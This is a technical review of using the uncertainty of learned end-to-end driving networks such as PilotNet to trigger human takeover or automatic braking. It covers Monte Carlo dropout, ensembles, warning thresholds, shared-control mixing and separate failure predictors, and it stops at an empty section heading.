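# Uncertainty of end-to-end driving policies as a trigger for human takeover

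## Learned driving policies, their uncertainty and what a takeover involves

An end-to-end driving policy is a neural network that maps a car's sensor data directly to steering, speed or a planned path. It learns the whole task from examples, whereas the older approach uses separate modules to recognise objects, predict their movement, plan a path and steer the car. An end-to-end policy usually drives well but sometimes fails, and the steering angle or path it outputs does not indicate how far to trust it. Since about 2017, researchers have therefore proposed measuring the network's uncertainty about each output and, when it rises, asking a human driver to take over or starting an automatic manoeuvre such as slowing down.

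### PilotNet

Much of the research on this proposal has used PilotNet, also called DAVE-2, a network from NVIDIA. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, built its training set from about 72 hours of human driving. Three cameras behind the windshield filmed the road while a computer logged the driver's steering. Training adjusted the network's parameters to reduce the squared difference between its steering command for each image and the human's. The command is 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, because a straight road has an infinite radius but an inverse radius of zero. The network is tiny by current standards, with nine layers and about 250,000 parameters. On the road it uses only the centre camera.

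On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns. In its simulator tests, the team counted each human intervention as six seconds of manual driving, to cover retaking control, re-centring the car and restarting the system. By that measure, 98% would mean one intervention every five minutes.

Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, reported an average of about 500 km of highway driving between takeovers, up from about 10 km for early versions. The later PilotNet output a planned path for a separate controller to follow, instead of a steering angle, because the path a car takes at a given steering angle also depends on the vehicle and the road surface. The field as a whole also moved towards planning. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, count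 a system as end-to-end if all of it is trained towards the final driving task, even if it has a lot of internal structure, and they list uncertainty-aware planning as an open problem. However, most experiments on uncertainty and takeover used networks like those of 2016, and their numbers may not hold for newer ones.

### Why small errors grow

Recordings of human driving alone are poor training data because people stay near the middle of the lane, so nearly every image shows the road from there. A policy that steers slightly wrong moves the car to where the images look a little different, steers slightly worse there, and drifts further. To counter this, NVIDIA's engineers added images shifted to the left and right, each paired with steering that would bring the car back. In their first outdoor test, a small wheeled robot still left the path after a few tens of metres. They suspected that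 the network could correct an error in position but not one in heading, and adding rotated images fixed the problem.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic account of the growth. Suppose a policy errs with probability ε on each step, measured in situations the human expert visited. If errors had no consequences, a drive of T steps would contain Tε of them on average. Because each error can carry the policy into situations the expert never visited, the expected number can reach the order of

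$$T^2\varepsilon .$$

PilotNet computed 30 commands a second, or 1,800 a minute. With one error in 10,000 steps, Tε is 0.18 errors a minute, while the bound T²ε is 324. The bound is a worst case, and a driver who recovers quickly from mistakes stays far below it, but it shows that a low error rate on recorded data guarantees little about errors on the road.

In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that when actions vary continuously, as steering does, a smooth, deterministic imitator's error in execution can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This happens in control problems they constructed, even though the system damps out disturbances when left alone. A policy can avoid this exponential growth by committing to several actions at a time or drawing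 its actions from a richer distribution. Expert data that spreads widely enough around the ideal path can also prevent it. NVIDIA's shifted and rotated images look like a rough, early version of this last remedy.

*DriveMLP* (2026) still describes imitation as the dominant way to train driving planners, because it scales to large stores of recorded human driving. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) examined how SimLingo, a recent camera-based policy, drove a set of simulated routes. Collisions accounted for roughly 80% of its failed routes, and it got into close encounters that its training data lacked. The researchers then had a software expert take over near such failures and trained the policy on what the expert did. Success in unfamiliar scenarios rose from 55% to 66%, so the policy still failed in about a third of them.

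A test on recorded drives cannot show drift, because the recording continues down the middle of the lane whatever the network outputs. Showing drift requires a closed-loop test, in which the policy's outputs move the car and so determine what it sees next. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) therefore treats low error on recorded data as necessary but not sufficient evidence that a policy can drive.

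Drift also explains why uncertainty is an appealing trigger for takeover. If the car is drifting into situations missing from its training data, a measure of how unfamiliar the situation is should rise before a crash. *ELLIPSE* (2026) describes uncertainty estimates as already widely used in robot training to decide when the robot should ask an expert for help.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the situation or the sensor data, such as noise in the image or an obstacle that some drivers pass on the left and others on the right. More training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the network has not learned, and more data could reduce it.

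NVIDIA's team encountered epistemic uncertainty while preparing a public demonstration in Las Vegas for January 2017. They recorded training data on the demonstration course during an unusual spell of rain. The car drove worse when the sun came out, and it no longer stayed in its lane after the organisers changed the fencing and banners around the track. Retraining on images with the new light and fences solved the problem.

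The difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty matters for a takeover trigger because, as Kendall and Gal point out, aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs unlike the training data. They add that large datasets remove most epistemic uncertainty, but this doesn't help with rare frames. Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the kind that can be reduced. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) rejects that definition in its title, but nearly all the driving studies rely on it.

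Epistemic uncertainty does not show in a network's ordinary output. A network that chooses between classes ends in a step called softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities that sum to one, and it is tempting to take a high probability for confidence. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, explain why this fails. Far from the training data the raw scores simply extrapolate, and softmax can convert them into a probability close to 1 for a class that no evidence supports. They also had the takeover idea in embryo. An uncertain classifier, they suggested, might pass its input to a human, as in a post office that sorts letters by zip code. (A letter can wait.)

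### Many outputs for one image

The workaround is to run many slightly different networks on the same image and measure how much their outputs vary. Methods differ in how they obtain these networks.

Monte Carlo dropout produces several steering predictions for the same image from a single trained network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, which keeps the network from memorising its examples. Engineers normally disable it after training so that the same image always yields the same steering. For Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on and run the image through the network T times, with different units off each time. The mean of the T outputs serves as the steering command and their spread as the uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani showed that this procedure approximates Bayesian inference if dropout precedes every weight layer.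 In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) ran 128 passes per image through a modified PilotNet, and an ordinary desktop computer kept up with their simulator's six frames a second.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same data for the same task. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tests a version in which each network starts from different random parameters, which is enough for training to produce different final parameters each time. During the drive, each network processes the image once, deterministically, and the disagreement among their outputs is the uncertainty. The method needs no change to the network's design, but it requires training every network and holding all of them in memory.

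A Bayesian neural network is based on the theory that the other two methods approximate. Each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. The distribution before training is called the prior and is typically a bell curve around zero. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to produce a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data well. One set of weights drawn from the posterior defines an ordinary network with one output, so repeated draws give a set of outputs. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network of useful size. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, compared three approximations. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moves through the space of weights collecting samples, and would be exact if it ran forever. Variational inference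 fits a simple bell-curve distribution to the posterior. The third was Monte Carlo dropout. To keep the computation manageable, they froze the image-processing layers and sampled only the last few layers, so uncertainty about what the image contains could affect their estimates only indirectly.

They also calculated how many samples are needed to guarantee a given accuracy when estimating what share of the sampled networks agrees with the chosen steering. Their bound requires 738 samples for an estimate within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. With 128 samples, it guarantees the estimate only to within about 12 points.

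### From the outputs to a number

Where the policy outputs a steering angle, the usual measure is the predictive variance. Write $\hat y_t$ for the angle on pass t. Kendall and Gal also let the network estimate, for each image, the noise $\hat\sigma_t^2$ to expect in the answer, and the total then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y)\approx\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t^{\,2}-\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t\Big)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat\sigma_t^{\,2}}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

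The epistemic part is the spread of the outputs and vanishes when all passes agree. Simpler versions use a constant for the aleatoric part.

Other policies choose among classes. Michelmore and colleagues in 2018 cut the steering range of their simulated car into 200 slices of a quarter of a degree each. Let $p_{t,c}$ be the probability of class c on pass t, and $\bar p_c$ its average over all passes. Predictive entropy measures the total uncertainty in that average:

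$$H=-\sum_c \bar p_c\log_2\bar p_c$$

Mutual information subtracts the entropy that the individual passes contain on average, and so keeps only the part due to disagreement between them:

$$I=H-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(-\sum_c p_{t,c}\log_2 p_{t,c}\Big)$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2, and a fair coin toss has one bit. An example with the classes left, straight and right shows what the subtraction does.

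| | Probabilities (left, straight, right) | Average over passes | Entropy | Average entropy of a single pass | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame A | (0.5, 0, 0.5) on every pass | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Frame B | (1, 0, 0) on half, (0, 0, 1) on half | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

Frame A could show a vehicle standing in the middle of the road, in a situation well covered by the training data, where human drivers passed on the left as often as on the right. Every sampled network therefore gives the two sides equal probability. More recordings would show the same even split, and either side is acceptable as long as the car commits to one. Frame B could show a construction site of a kind absent from the training data. Half the sampled networks predict left and half predict right, each with full confidence. If only one side is open, half the networks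 are wrong, and training on such sites would resolve the disagreement. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the same in both frames. An alarm based on mutual information would go off only in frame B, where there is better reason to call a human.

Frame A is a problem for policies that output an angle. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues observe that the best single answer under a squared loss is the mean of the possible angles, and the mean of left and right is straight into the obstacle. A PilotNet trained on frame A would therefore tend to output "straight" on every pass. The spread of its outputs would be close to zero, and only a learned noise term could reveal the problem. These formulas also miss any error that all the sampled networks share. If every pass returns (1, 0, 0) but the road goes right, entropy and mutual information are both zero.

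### From the number to an alarm

The alarm sounds when uncertainty exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal let their simulated car drive until it crashed, recorded the uncertainty a given number of seconds before each crash and during stretches of normal driving, and looked for a value that separated the two groups. Grewal and colleagues needed only data from normal driving. They fitted a probability distribution to the uncertainty and set the threshold so that a chosen small fraction of normal driving, from 5% down to 0.001%, would exceed it.

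To score an alarm, researchers divide a drive into short windows and check whether the alarm sounded in each one and whether a failure followed. In a hypothetical example with 1,000 windows, 20 precede a crash. The alarm sounds in 16 of those 20 and in 98 of the other 980.

- The true positive rate is the share of failures that the alarm announced, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Recall is another name for it.
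- The false positive rate is the share of safe windows with an alarm, here 98 of 980, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that a failure followed, here 16 of 114, or 14%.

A false positive rate of 10% sounds tolerable, and yet six alarms in seven are false, because safe windows so outnumber the others. Precision therefore depends on how often the car fails in the test. A test packed with failures yields a much better precision than the same alarm would have on an ordinary commute. Some studies combine precision P and recall R into one score. Grewal and colleagues use

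$$F_3=\frac{10\,P\,R}{9\,P+R},$$

which weights recall heavily on the ground that a missed failure costs more than a false alarm. The invented alarm scores 54%, a respectable number for something a driver might switch off within the hour.

Each threshold gives one pair of true and false positive rates. Plotting the pairs for all thresholds produces the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, and the area under it, the AUC, summarizes the uncertainty measure's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen window before a failure has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Like the two rates, the AUC does not reflect how rare failures are.

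### Who takes over

A takeover happens whenever a person takes control from the automated system, whether or not the system issued a takeover request. How an alarm can help depends on what that person was doing beforehand.

A safety driver is trained to monitor a test vehicle and take control when necessary. NVIDIA's safety drivers also had an in-car screen showing PilotNet's planned path, so they could sometimes see a mistake before the car made it. For such drivers, an alarm supplements the monitoring they already do. The figure of 500 km between takeovers reflects when these drivers judged they should intervene, without any uncertainty signal.

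The driver of a partly automated car has the same duty but lacks the training. The car steers and controls its speed, while the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. SAE International, an engineering body whose automation scale is used by most of the industry, calls this Level 2. At Level 3, the driver may look away from the road under certain conditions, and regulations require the car to request a takeover when those conditions end. A driver who was reading must understand the situation before they can steer usefully, and the car has to keep driving acceptably until then.

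In a driverless car, at Level 4 or 5, nobody on board is required to respond. Grewal and colleagues place their monitor at Level 4 and allow it either to request a human or to start a fail-safe manoeuvre. Only the manoeuvre is dependable at that level, since the human may be asleep or absent. An uncertainty alarm there triggers an automatic fallback that does not depend on how a human reacts.

### What has to go right

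For uncertainty to trigger a successful takeover, four conditions must hold. First, the signal must rise when the policy is about to fail, which it will not do for an error that all the sampled networks share. Second, it must rise early, because a measure that peaks only as the wheels leave the road gives no time to act. The relevant quantity is therefore the warning time, from the first alarm to the crash or road departure that follows. Third, the takeover time, from the alarm until the person has regained control of the car, must be shorter than the warning time. Fourth, alarms must be rare enough for people to heed them.

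These conditions conflict. With a lower threshold, the alarm sounds sooner and catches more failures, but it also sounds more often when the road is safe. After enough false alarms, a driver will look up more slowly or not at all, which cancels the warning time gained by lowering the threshold.

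## The case for handing over when the policy's own uncertainty rises

In *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, McAllister, Gal and colleagues (2017) argued that driving software in general should carry the uncertainty of everything it computes forward to the point where it chooses an action. Other researchers soon turned this idea into rules for sharing control with a person. A 2018 proposal mixes the person's steering with the network's according to the uncertainty, and a 2019 proposal uses graded warnings, the most serious of which tells the person to take over.

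### Carrying uncertainty through to the decision

McAllister and colleagues wrote mainly about modular cars, in which perception, prediction and decision components run one after another. If each component passes on only its best guess, the next one uses that guess as if it were certain. They cite the first fatal crash of a car with assisted driving, in which the perception component misclassified the white side of a trailer as bright sky. The error passed into motion planning, and the car kept driving.

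The paper's main example is an intersection. An oncoming car is about to turn across the automated car's path, and the perception component misses both its indicator and its position in the turning lane. Suppose the component gives a 70% probability that the other car is in the straight-ahead lane and 30% that it is in the turning lane. If it passes on only "straight ahead", the rest of the system plans as though a turn were impossible. If it passes on both probabilities, the prediction component can work out how likely the two paths are to cross, and the car can slow down even though its best guess was wrong.

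For the last step they recommend Bayesian decision theory, which means choosing the action with the best expected outcome. Let p be the probability of a collision if the car drives on, L the cost of a collision and c the cost of braking for nothing. Braking is the right choice when

$$pL>c .$$

If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as needless braking, any probability of a turn above 0.1% justifies braking. A car that acted only on its best guess would not brake until a turn was more likely than not.

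The same reasoning applies to a handover, where c is the burden of disturbing a person. The left side also needs a factor q, the probability that the person prevents the collision once alerted, so the condition becomes pqL > c. An alarm can meet this condition even if most alarms are false, as long as people respond to them well enough. The weak point is p, because a takeover trigger has to substitute the spread of a steering network's outputs, which is not a collision probability.

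End-to-end policies make the argument easier to put into practice. In a modular car, every component would have to accept and output probability distributions, which McAllister and colleagues concede is hard to do in real time. A single network from camera to steering has no such interfaces between components. *Deep Neural Network Perception Models and Robust Autonomous Driving Systems* (2020), a review, rates model uncertainty as much harder to evaluate in a modular system than in an end-to-end one. McAllister and colleagues also describe epistemic uncertainty as a measure of how close a new situation is to those seen before. If that is right, nobody has to list the dangerous situations in advance or collect examples of the policy's crashes, which is probably the best reason to want a trigger of this kind.

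Little of their paper is about handing over, though. They mention an alarm that tells the passenger to take control when the car cannot determine what to do, as one way for a car to explain itself. They chiefly want a car that drives more cautiously when it is uncertain, so their argument supports automatic braking at least as well as human takeover. They also admit that the available approximations can underestimate the variance, and that it can be hard to tell whether a system needs a better uncertainty estimate or a better model.

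Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, including McAllister, later tested the general idea in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026). They ran a modular planner in closed loop on nuPlan, a benchmark of simulated traffic, and paired it with each of two closely related predictors of other vehicles' movements. Only one predictor had learned to account for perception's uncertainty about each object's class. Planning eight seconds ahead, the planner scored 0.79 with that predictor and 0.55 with the other.

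The gap is less impressive given that a crude baseline, which assumes every vehicle keeps its present velocity, scored 0.72. nuPlan also supplies no class uncertainties, so the better predictor ran without the input that distinguished it from the other. Shah and colleagues credit its better calibration, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often things happen, but the standard calibration error on the eight-second forecasts was 0.13 for both predictors. The result is encouraging for the use of uncertainty in planning, but it involved no human takeover.

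### Mixing the person's steering with the network's

In *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control*, Amini, Soleimany and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to a steering network for a real car. They fitted a Toyota Prius with sensors and recorded more than seven hours of driving on different kinds of road, at different times of day and in varied weather. Their network resembled PilotNet and ran in real time on the car's computer.

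They modified Monte Carlo dropout by using spatial dropout, which switches off whole feature maps instead of single units. The layers that process an image produce these maps, and each map is a grid showing where in the image a certain pattern occurs, such as an edge at a particular angle. Neighbouring units in a map carry much the same information, so switching off single units at random removes little of it. With whole maps switched off, the network has to steer without some of the patterns on each pass.

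Spatial dropout scored 1.74 and ordinary dropout 2.67 on a measure that penalises large errors made with low uncertainty, so lower is better. The measure divides the steering error by the predicted variance, so a network could also improve its score by predicting higher variance everywhere. The variance also rose in tight bends, which were rare in the training data, and this finding is more useful for a takeover trigger.

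They then proposed a rule for sharing control. With $u_N$ for the network's steering command and $u_H$ for the human's, the car executes

$$u=(1-\sigma)\,u_N+\sigma\,u_H,\qquad \sigma=\kappa\,\mathrm{Var}(y),$$

where κ is a constant that an engineer tunes. On a familiar road the variance is small and the network does nearly all the steering. As the variance grows, so does the human's share. There is no alarm and no moment of handover, which spares the driver an abrupt transfer of control, but the driver has to keep steering the whole time for $u_H$ to mean anything.

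The rule breaks down when both parties are right in different ways. Suppose a car is standing in the road 20 metres ahead. The human steers left around it and the network steers right, each along a curve with a radius of 50 metres. Over a distance x, a curve of radius r moves the car sideways by roughly x²/2r, so either command alone would move it 4 metres. The mixture does this:

| Weight of the human's steering (σ) | Turning radius | Sideways movement after 20 m |
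|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 m | 4 m to the right |
| 0.25 | 100 m | 2 m to the right |
| 0.5 | infinite | none |
| 0.75 | 100 m | 2 m to the left |
| 1 | 50 m | 4 m to the left |

At equal weights the car drives straight into the obstacle. If the car needs 2 metres to get past, every weight between 0.25 and 0.75 ends in a collision. Because σ follows the variance, a gradual rise in uncertainty takes σ through this range.

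Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, showed that averaging a safe human path with a safe machine path can produce an unsafe one. He proved that such averaging is in general not the best choice when either party has more than one reasonable path. Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem, because the machine overrides a safe human choice if its weight is much larger and is no help if the human's weight is much larger. Trautman proposed that the machine instead consider several safe paths and take one close to the human's, but he reported no experiments.

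Linear mixing is still one of the most widely used methods for sharing control between a person and a robot, according to Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*. For a remotely operated robot arm, they add a filter after the mixing to adjust commands that would bring the arm too close to an obstacle. In simulation and in a virtual-reality study with ten participants, the filter kept the arm further from obstacles without making the task harder. However, the filter needs the obstacles' positions, which a network that outputs only a steering command does not provide.

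A second weakness of the Prius rule is that it gives the driver's correction the least weight when the network's variance is low, even if the network is wrong. Suppose σ is 0.1, the network steers straight at the standing car and the driver steers left as before. The driver's command gets a weight of one tenth, so the car moves 40 centimetres to the side instead of 4 metres. An ordinary takeover would give the driver full control. The formula also puts no upper limit on σ, and above 1 it gives the network's command a negative weight, so a working controller would need to cap σ.

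Amini and colleagues did not report any real or simulated drives under the mixed controller. They measured how well the network predicted steering and how its variance behaved. These results support the uncertainty estimate but do not test the rule for using it.

### Decision confidence and the three warnings

In the 2019 paper by Michelmore and colleagues, the car follows one steering decision rather than an average, and the uncertainty determines whether it continues, slows down, or stops and calls for a person. They worked in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with a PilotNet modified to choose among classes of steering angle.

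Their central measure is called real-time decision confidence. Let $\pi(o)$ be the steering the car chooses for image o, and $f^{w}(o)$ the steering that a network with randomly drawn weights w would choose. The decision confidence is the probability that the two differ by no more than a tolerance ε:

$$\eta_2=P\big(|f^{w}(o)-\pi(o)|\le\varepsilon\big).$$

The car estimates its decision confidence by sampling many networks and calculating the share whose steering falls within a set tolerance of its own. Suppose steering runs from −1 to 1, the car has chosen 0.2 and the tolerance is 0.1. If 480 of 738 sampled networks choose a value between 0.1 and 0.3, the decision confidence is about 0.65.

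This confidence measure handles the obstacle in the road better than variance does. If half the sampled networks steer left and half steer right, the confidence in either choice is about 0.5. If the car chose the average, straight ahead, the confidence would be near zero, because hardly any sampled network would steer that way. The tolerance keeps trivial differences in steering from counting as disagreement.

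Three warnings follow from decision confidence and mutual information. The researchers numbered them 0 to 2.

| Warning | Condition | What the car does | What the person is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Confidence at least 0.7, mutual information at most 0.45 | Drives on | Nothing |
| 0 | Confidence at least 0.7, mutual information above 0.45 | Slows down | Nothing |
| 1, standard | Confidence from 0.6 to below 0.7 | Slows down | There may be a hazard |
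| 2, severe | Confidence below 0.6 | Brakes safely | Take control |

Warning 0 covers cases where most of the sampled networks agree but a minority strongly favor a different answer. If each network assigns all its probability to one of two steering classes, mutual information, if measured in bits, passes 0.45 once a little under 10% of the networks are in the minority. Decision confidence can still be 0.9 at that point. However, mutual information doesn't account for how far apart the classes are. A split between steering 0.2 and 0.3 scores the same as one between hard left and hard right, so the car may slow down over a difference that rightly wouldn't affect decision confidence.

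A strength of the design is that the car is already braking when it calls for a takeover, rather than waiting for the person to act. If nobody responds, it should come to a stop. Michelmore and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that safer thresholds prompt the user more often.

### What 738 samples guarantee

The car can only estimate decision confidence, because it cannot run every possible network. Each sampled network either agrees with the chosen steering or does not, so the estimate works like an opinion poll. For n independent samples, a Chernoff bound limits the probability that the estimate $\hat\eta_2$ is off by more than θ:

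$$P\big(|\hat\eta_2-\eta_2|>\theta\big)\le 2e^{-2n\theta^2}.$$

Requiring the right side to be at most γ and solving for n gives

$$n\ge\frac{1}{2\theta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}.$$

For an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, θ and γ are both 0.05. The first factor is then 200 and the logarithm of 40 is 3.689, so n must be at least 737.8, which rounds up to 738.

This precision matters because the thresholds are only 0.1 apart. With an error of up to 0.05, an estimate of 0.65 could mean a true confidence anywhere from 0.60 to 0.70. The 2018 simulator study used 128 samples, which guarantees only that the error is at most about 0.12, more than the gap between the thresholds. A frame with a true confidence of 0.70, which calls for no warning, could then produce an estimate of 0.58 and stop the car.

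PilotNet issues 30 commands a second, so estimating the uncertainty of each one from 738 samples would require about 22,000 passes through the network every second. The desktop computer in the 2018 study managed 768 passes a second. At that rate, one estimate takes nearly a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 13 metres.

Sampling can be made less computationally demanding. Michelmore and colleagues sampled only the last layers, so the heavy image processing needs to run just once per frame, and the samples can run in parallel. Their bound on the number of samples is also pessimistic. The usual normal approximation from opinion polling gives about 385 samples for the same precision, and they point to methods that stop sampling early. The computation required still motivated other work, including *Efficient and Robust LiDAR-Based End-to-End Navigation* (Liu, Amini and colleagues,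 2021), which replaced sampling with a network that estimates its own uncertainty in a single pass. Earlier proposals had used uncertainty to trigger takeovers, but this system used it to combine its control predictions and needed fewer takeovers when sensors failed on a full-scale vehicle.

The 95% confidence level applies to each frame separately. A minute of driving contains 1,800 frames, and the bound allows up to 90 of those estimates to be off by more than 0.05. To guarantee all 1,800 at once with 95% confidence, γ must fall to 0.05/1,800, which raises the requirement to 2,237 samples per frame. This is only about three times as many because the number of samples grows with the logarithm of 1/γ.

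The guarantee has a larger gap that more samples cannot fix. It covers only how closely the estimate matches the share of possible networks that agree with the decision, so confidence is still high when nearly all of them make the same mistake. A guarantee about the driving itself has to cover whole trajectories. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021) computed guaranteed lower bounds on the probability of reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states in *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, but for control benchmarks, not for driving from camera images.

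### The obstacle test

Michelmore and colleagues tested the warnings on a single stretch of simulated road. The car started 40 metres from a stationary vehicle. Its network had been trained on recordings of safe human driving in the same scenario, all made in clear weather at midday.

In the first stage of the experiment, the car drove repeatedly towards the obstacle without a warning system while the researchers observed how its uncertainty developed. In the second, they used these observations to set thresholds and ran the car again with the warnings on. They preferred such closed-loop runs to recorded drives, which may contain situations that the car's own driving would never produce.

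In unfamiliar conditions, the network trained by variational inference had an estimated 0.00 probability of staying safe without the warnings and 0.90 with them. In familiar conditions, the probability was 1.00, and the car never stopped to ask for a person to take over. Each estimate has an error margin of 0.05. The bound used for sampled networks also applies to these simulated runs, so each estimate would require 738 runs at 95% confidence.

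The car's own braking produced the gain. No person took over in the simulation, and a car that stops short of an obstacle counts as safe whether or not anyone later drives it around the obstacle. The test therefore measured an emergency brake triggered by uncertainty. A human would have had little time to do the same job. If the car was travelling at 50 km/h, it would have covered the 40 metres in 2.9 seconds, so even an alarm on the first frame would have left less than that for a driver to notice it, understand the scene and act.

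The choice of thresholds further limits the result. The researchers set them after watching the uncertainty peak as the vehicle approached a parked car, then tested whether it stopped for the same kind of obstacle. They say the procedure generalises to any scenario an engineer would like to test. That may be true, but the engineer has to think of the scenario first, and epistemic uncertainty was attractive mainly because it might catch situations nobody had thought of. The study does not show whether a threshold tuned on a parked car would catch a missing lane marking or a pedestrian.

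The two figures also leave out an important case, unfamiliar conditions with no danger ahead. A car that braked whenever the weather looked new could score well in both runs but would also brake needlessly in harmless drizzle. However, mutual information spiked as the car neared the obstacle, which suggests that the obstacle, and not only the weather, contributed to the rise. Settling the question would require many drives through harmless but unfamiliar scenes with the warnings switched on, as well as crashes that were not used to set the thresholds. The paper's other test, on a roundabout, ran without the warnings.

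The idea is still current. Guan and colleagues list uncertainty thresholds among the ways to decide when a learned policy should defer to a safer mode, such as conservative braking or rule-based lane keeping. They caution that uncertainty estimates can be poorly calibrated when conditions differ from the training data, and a takeover trigger has to work in those conditions.

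## The case for a separate failure predictor

A policy can be confidently wrong, as when all the sampled networks agree on a bad command, and it can also be uncertain when no takeover is needed, as when they disagree over which of two safe gaps to take. Several research groups therefore want to trigger takeover with something other than the policy's own uncertainty. Some train a failure predictor, a model that learns from the policy's past errors to predict future ones. Others use an input monitor, which flags camera images unlike the training images without using the policy.

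*REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sorts driving situations by whether the scene resembles the training data and whether the planner's uncertainty is low. It counts a situation as safe only if both are true. A trigger based on uncertainty misses unfamiliar scenes where uncertainty is low. The paper's example is an unprotected turn across traffic that was absent from its planner's training data. An input monitor misses familiar scenes where uncertainty is high, such as the paper's example of a left turn in dense traffic where the planned path ended in a collision.

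A check combining scene familiarity and planner uncertainty was tested on the nuPlan benchmark with four planners, which receive the positions of other vehicles and a map instead of camera images. It caught 91% of the situations classed as unsafe, against 66% for a check on familiarity alone and 55% for one on uncertainty alone. However, about 11 of the 91 percentage points come from scenes classed as "unfamiliar and certain", which in this test meant unfamiliar scenes where the planner committed no violation. The result supports checking both the scene and the plan, but it does not measure how often a planner is confidently wrong.

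### Learning where a policy fails

In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) made what they believed was the first attempt to predict an automated driving model's failures. They had about 150,000 sequences of driving in Switzerland, with camera images and the human driver's steering and speed, and split the sequences into three equal parts. They trained a driving network on the first part. It takes the four latest images, a quarter of a second apart, and recent steering and speed, and outputs a steering-wheel angle and a speed. They then ran it on the second part, marked where it departed from the human, and trained another network of nearly the same design to predict those marks. They tested both networks on the third part. The split was necessary because a network does unusually well on its own training examples, so its errors there would understate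 its errors elsewhere.

Write $A_t$ and $S_t$ for the human's steering angle and speed at time t, and $\bar A_t$ and $\bar S_t$ for the network's. A failure occurs when either gap reaches its threshold:

$$g_t=1\quad\text{if}\quad |A_t-\bar A_t|\ge T_a\ \ \text{or}\ \ |S_t-\bar S_t|\ge T_s .$$

The predictor estimates whether $g$ will equal 1 at any point from now until eight steps (2 seconds) ahead. Hecker and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of three definitions of failure. The strictest sets the thresholds at 5° and 2 km/h, the middle one at 7° and 3 km/h, and the loosest at 10° and 5 km/h. The angles are those of the steering wheel, which turns much further than the road wheels. The driving network's average steering error was 3.66°, so under the strictest definition an error not far above average counts as a failure.

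The researchers ranked the scenes by predicted risk and handed the riskiest to the human until a chosen share of the driving was manual. They compared this with alarms at regular intervals that used the same amount of human driving. With 10% manual driving, the predictor improved safety by 6.9% under the strictest definition of failure and by 52.5% under the loosest.

These percentages make sense if they compare the failures that remain. On that reading, a gain of 52.5% at 10% manual driving means that regular alarms leave 1.525 times as many failures as the predictor does. The percentages cannot refer to failures prevented. Regular alarms that cover 40% of the driving should prevent about 40% of the failures, so the 349.9% gain reported at that level under the loosest definition would mean that the predictor prevented 180% of them. The table converts the gains using the first reading.

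| Manual driving | Failures left by regular alarms | Left by the predictor, strictest definition | Left by the predictor, loosest definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 84% | 59% |
| 25% | 75% | 63% | 30% |
| 40% | 60% | 44% | 13% |

Under the loosest definition, handing over the riskiest tenth of the driving prevents about 41% of the failures, roughly four times as many as regular alarms would. Hecker and colleagues suspect that the gains are smaller under the strictest definition because noise in the recorded steering and speed matters more there. The strictest definition may also limit the gains by counting more scenes as failures. If half of all scenes count as failures, a tenth of the driving can contain at most a fifth of them.

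They ran the same test with Monte Carlo dropout, handing over the scenes where the driving network's outputs varied most. The failure predictor did clearly better, though they show the comparison only as a curve. They attribute its lead to having trained it specifically for this purpose.

### The limits of the Swiss test

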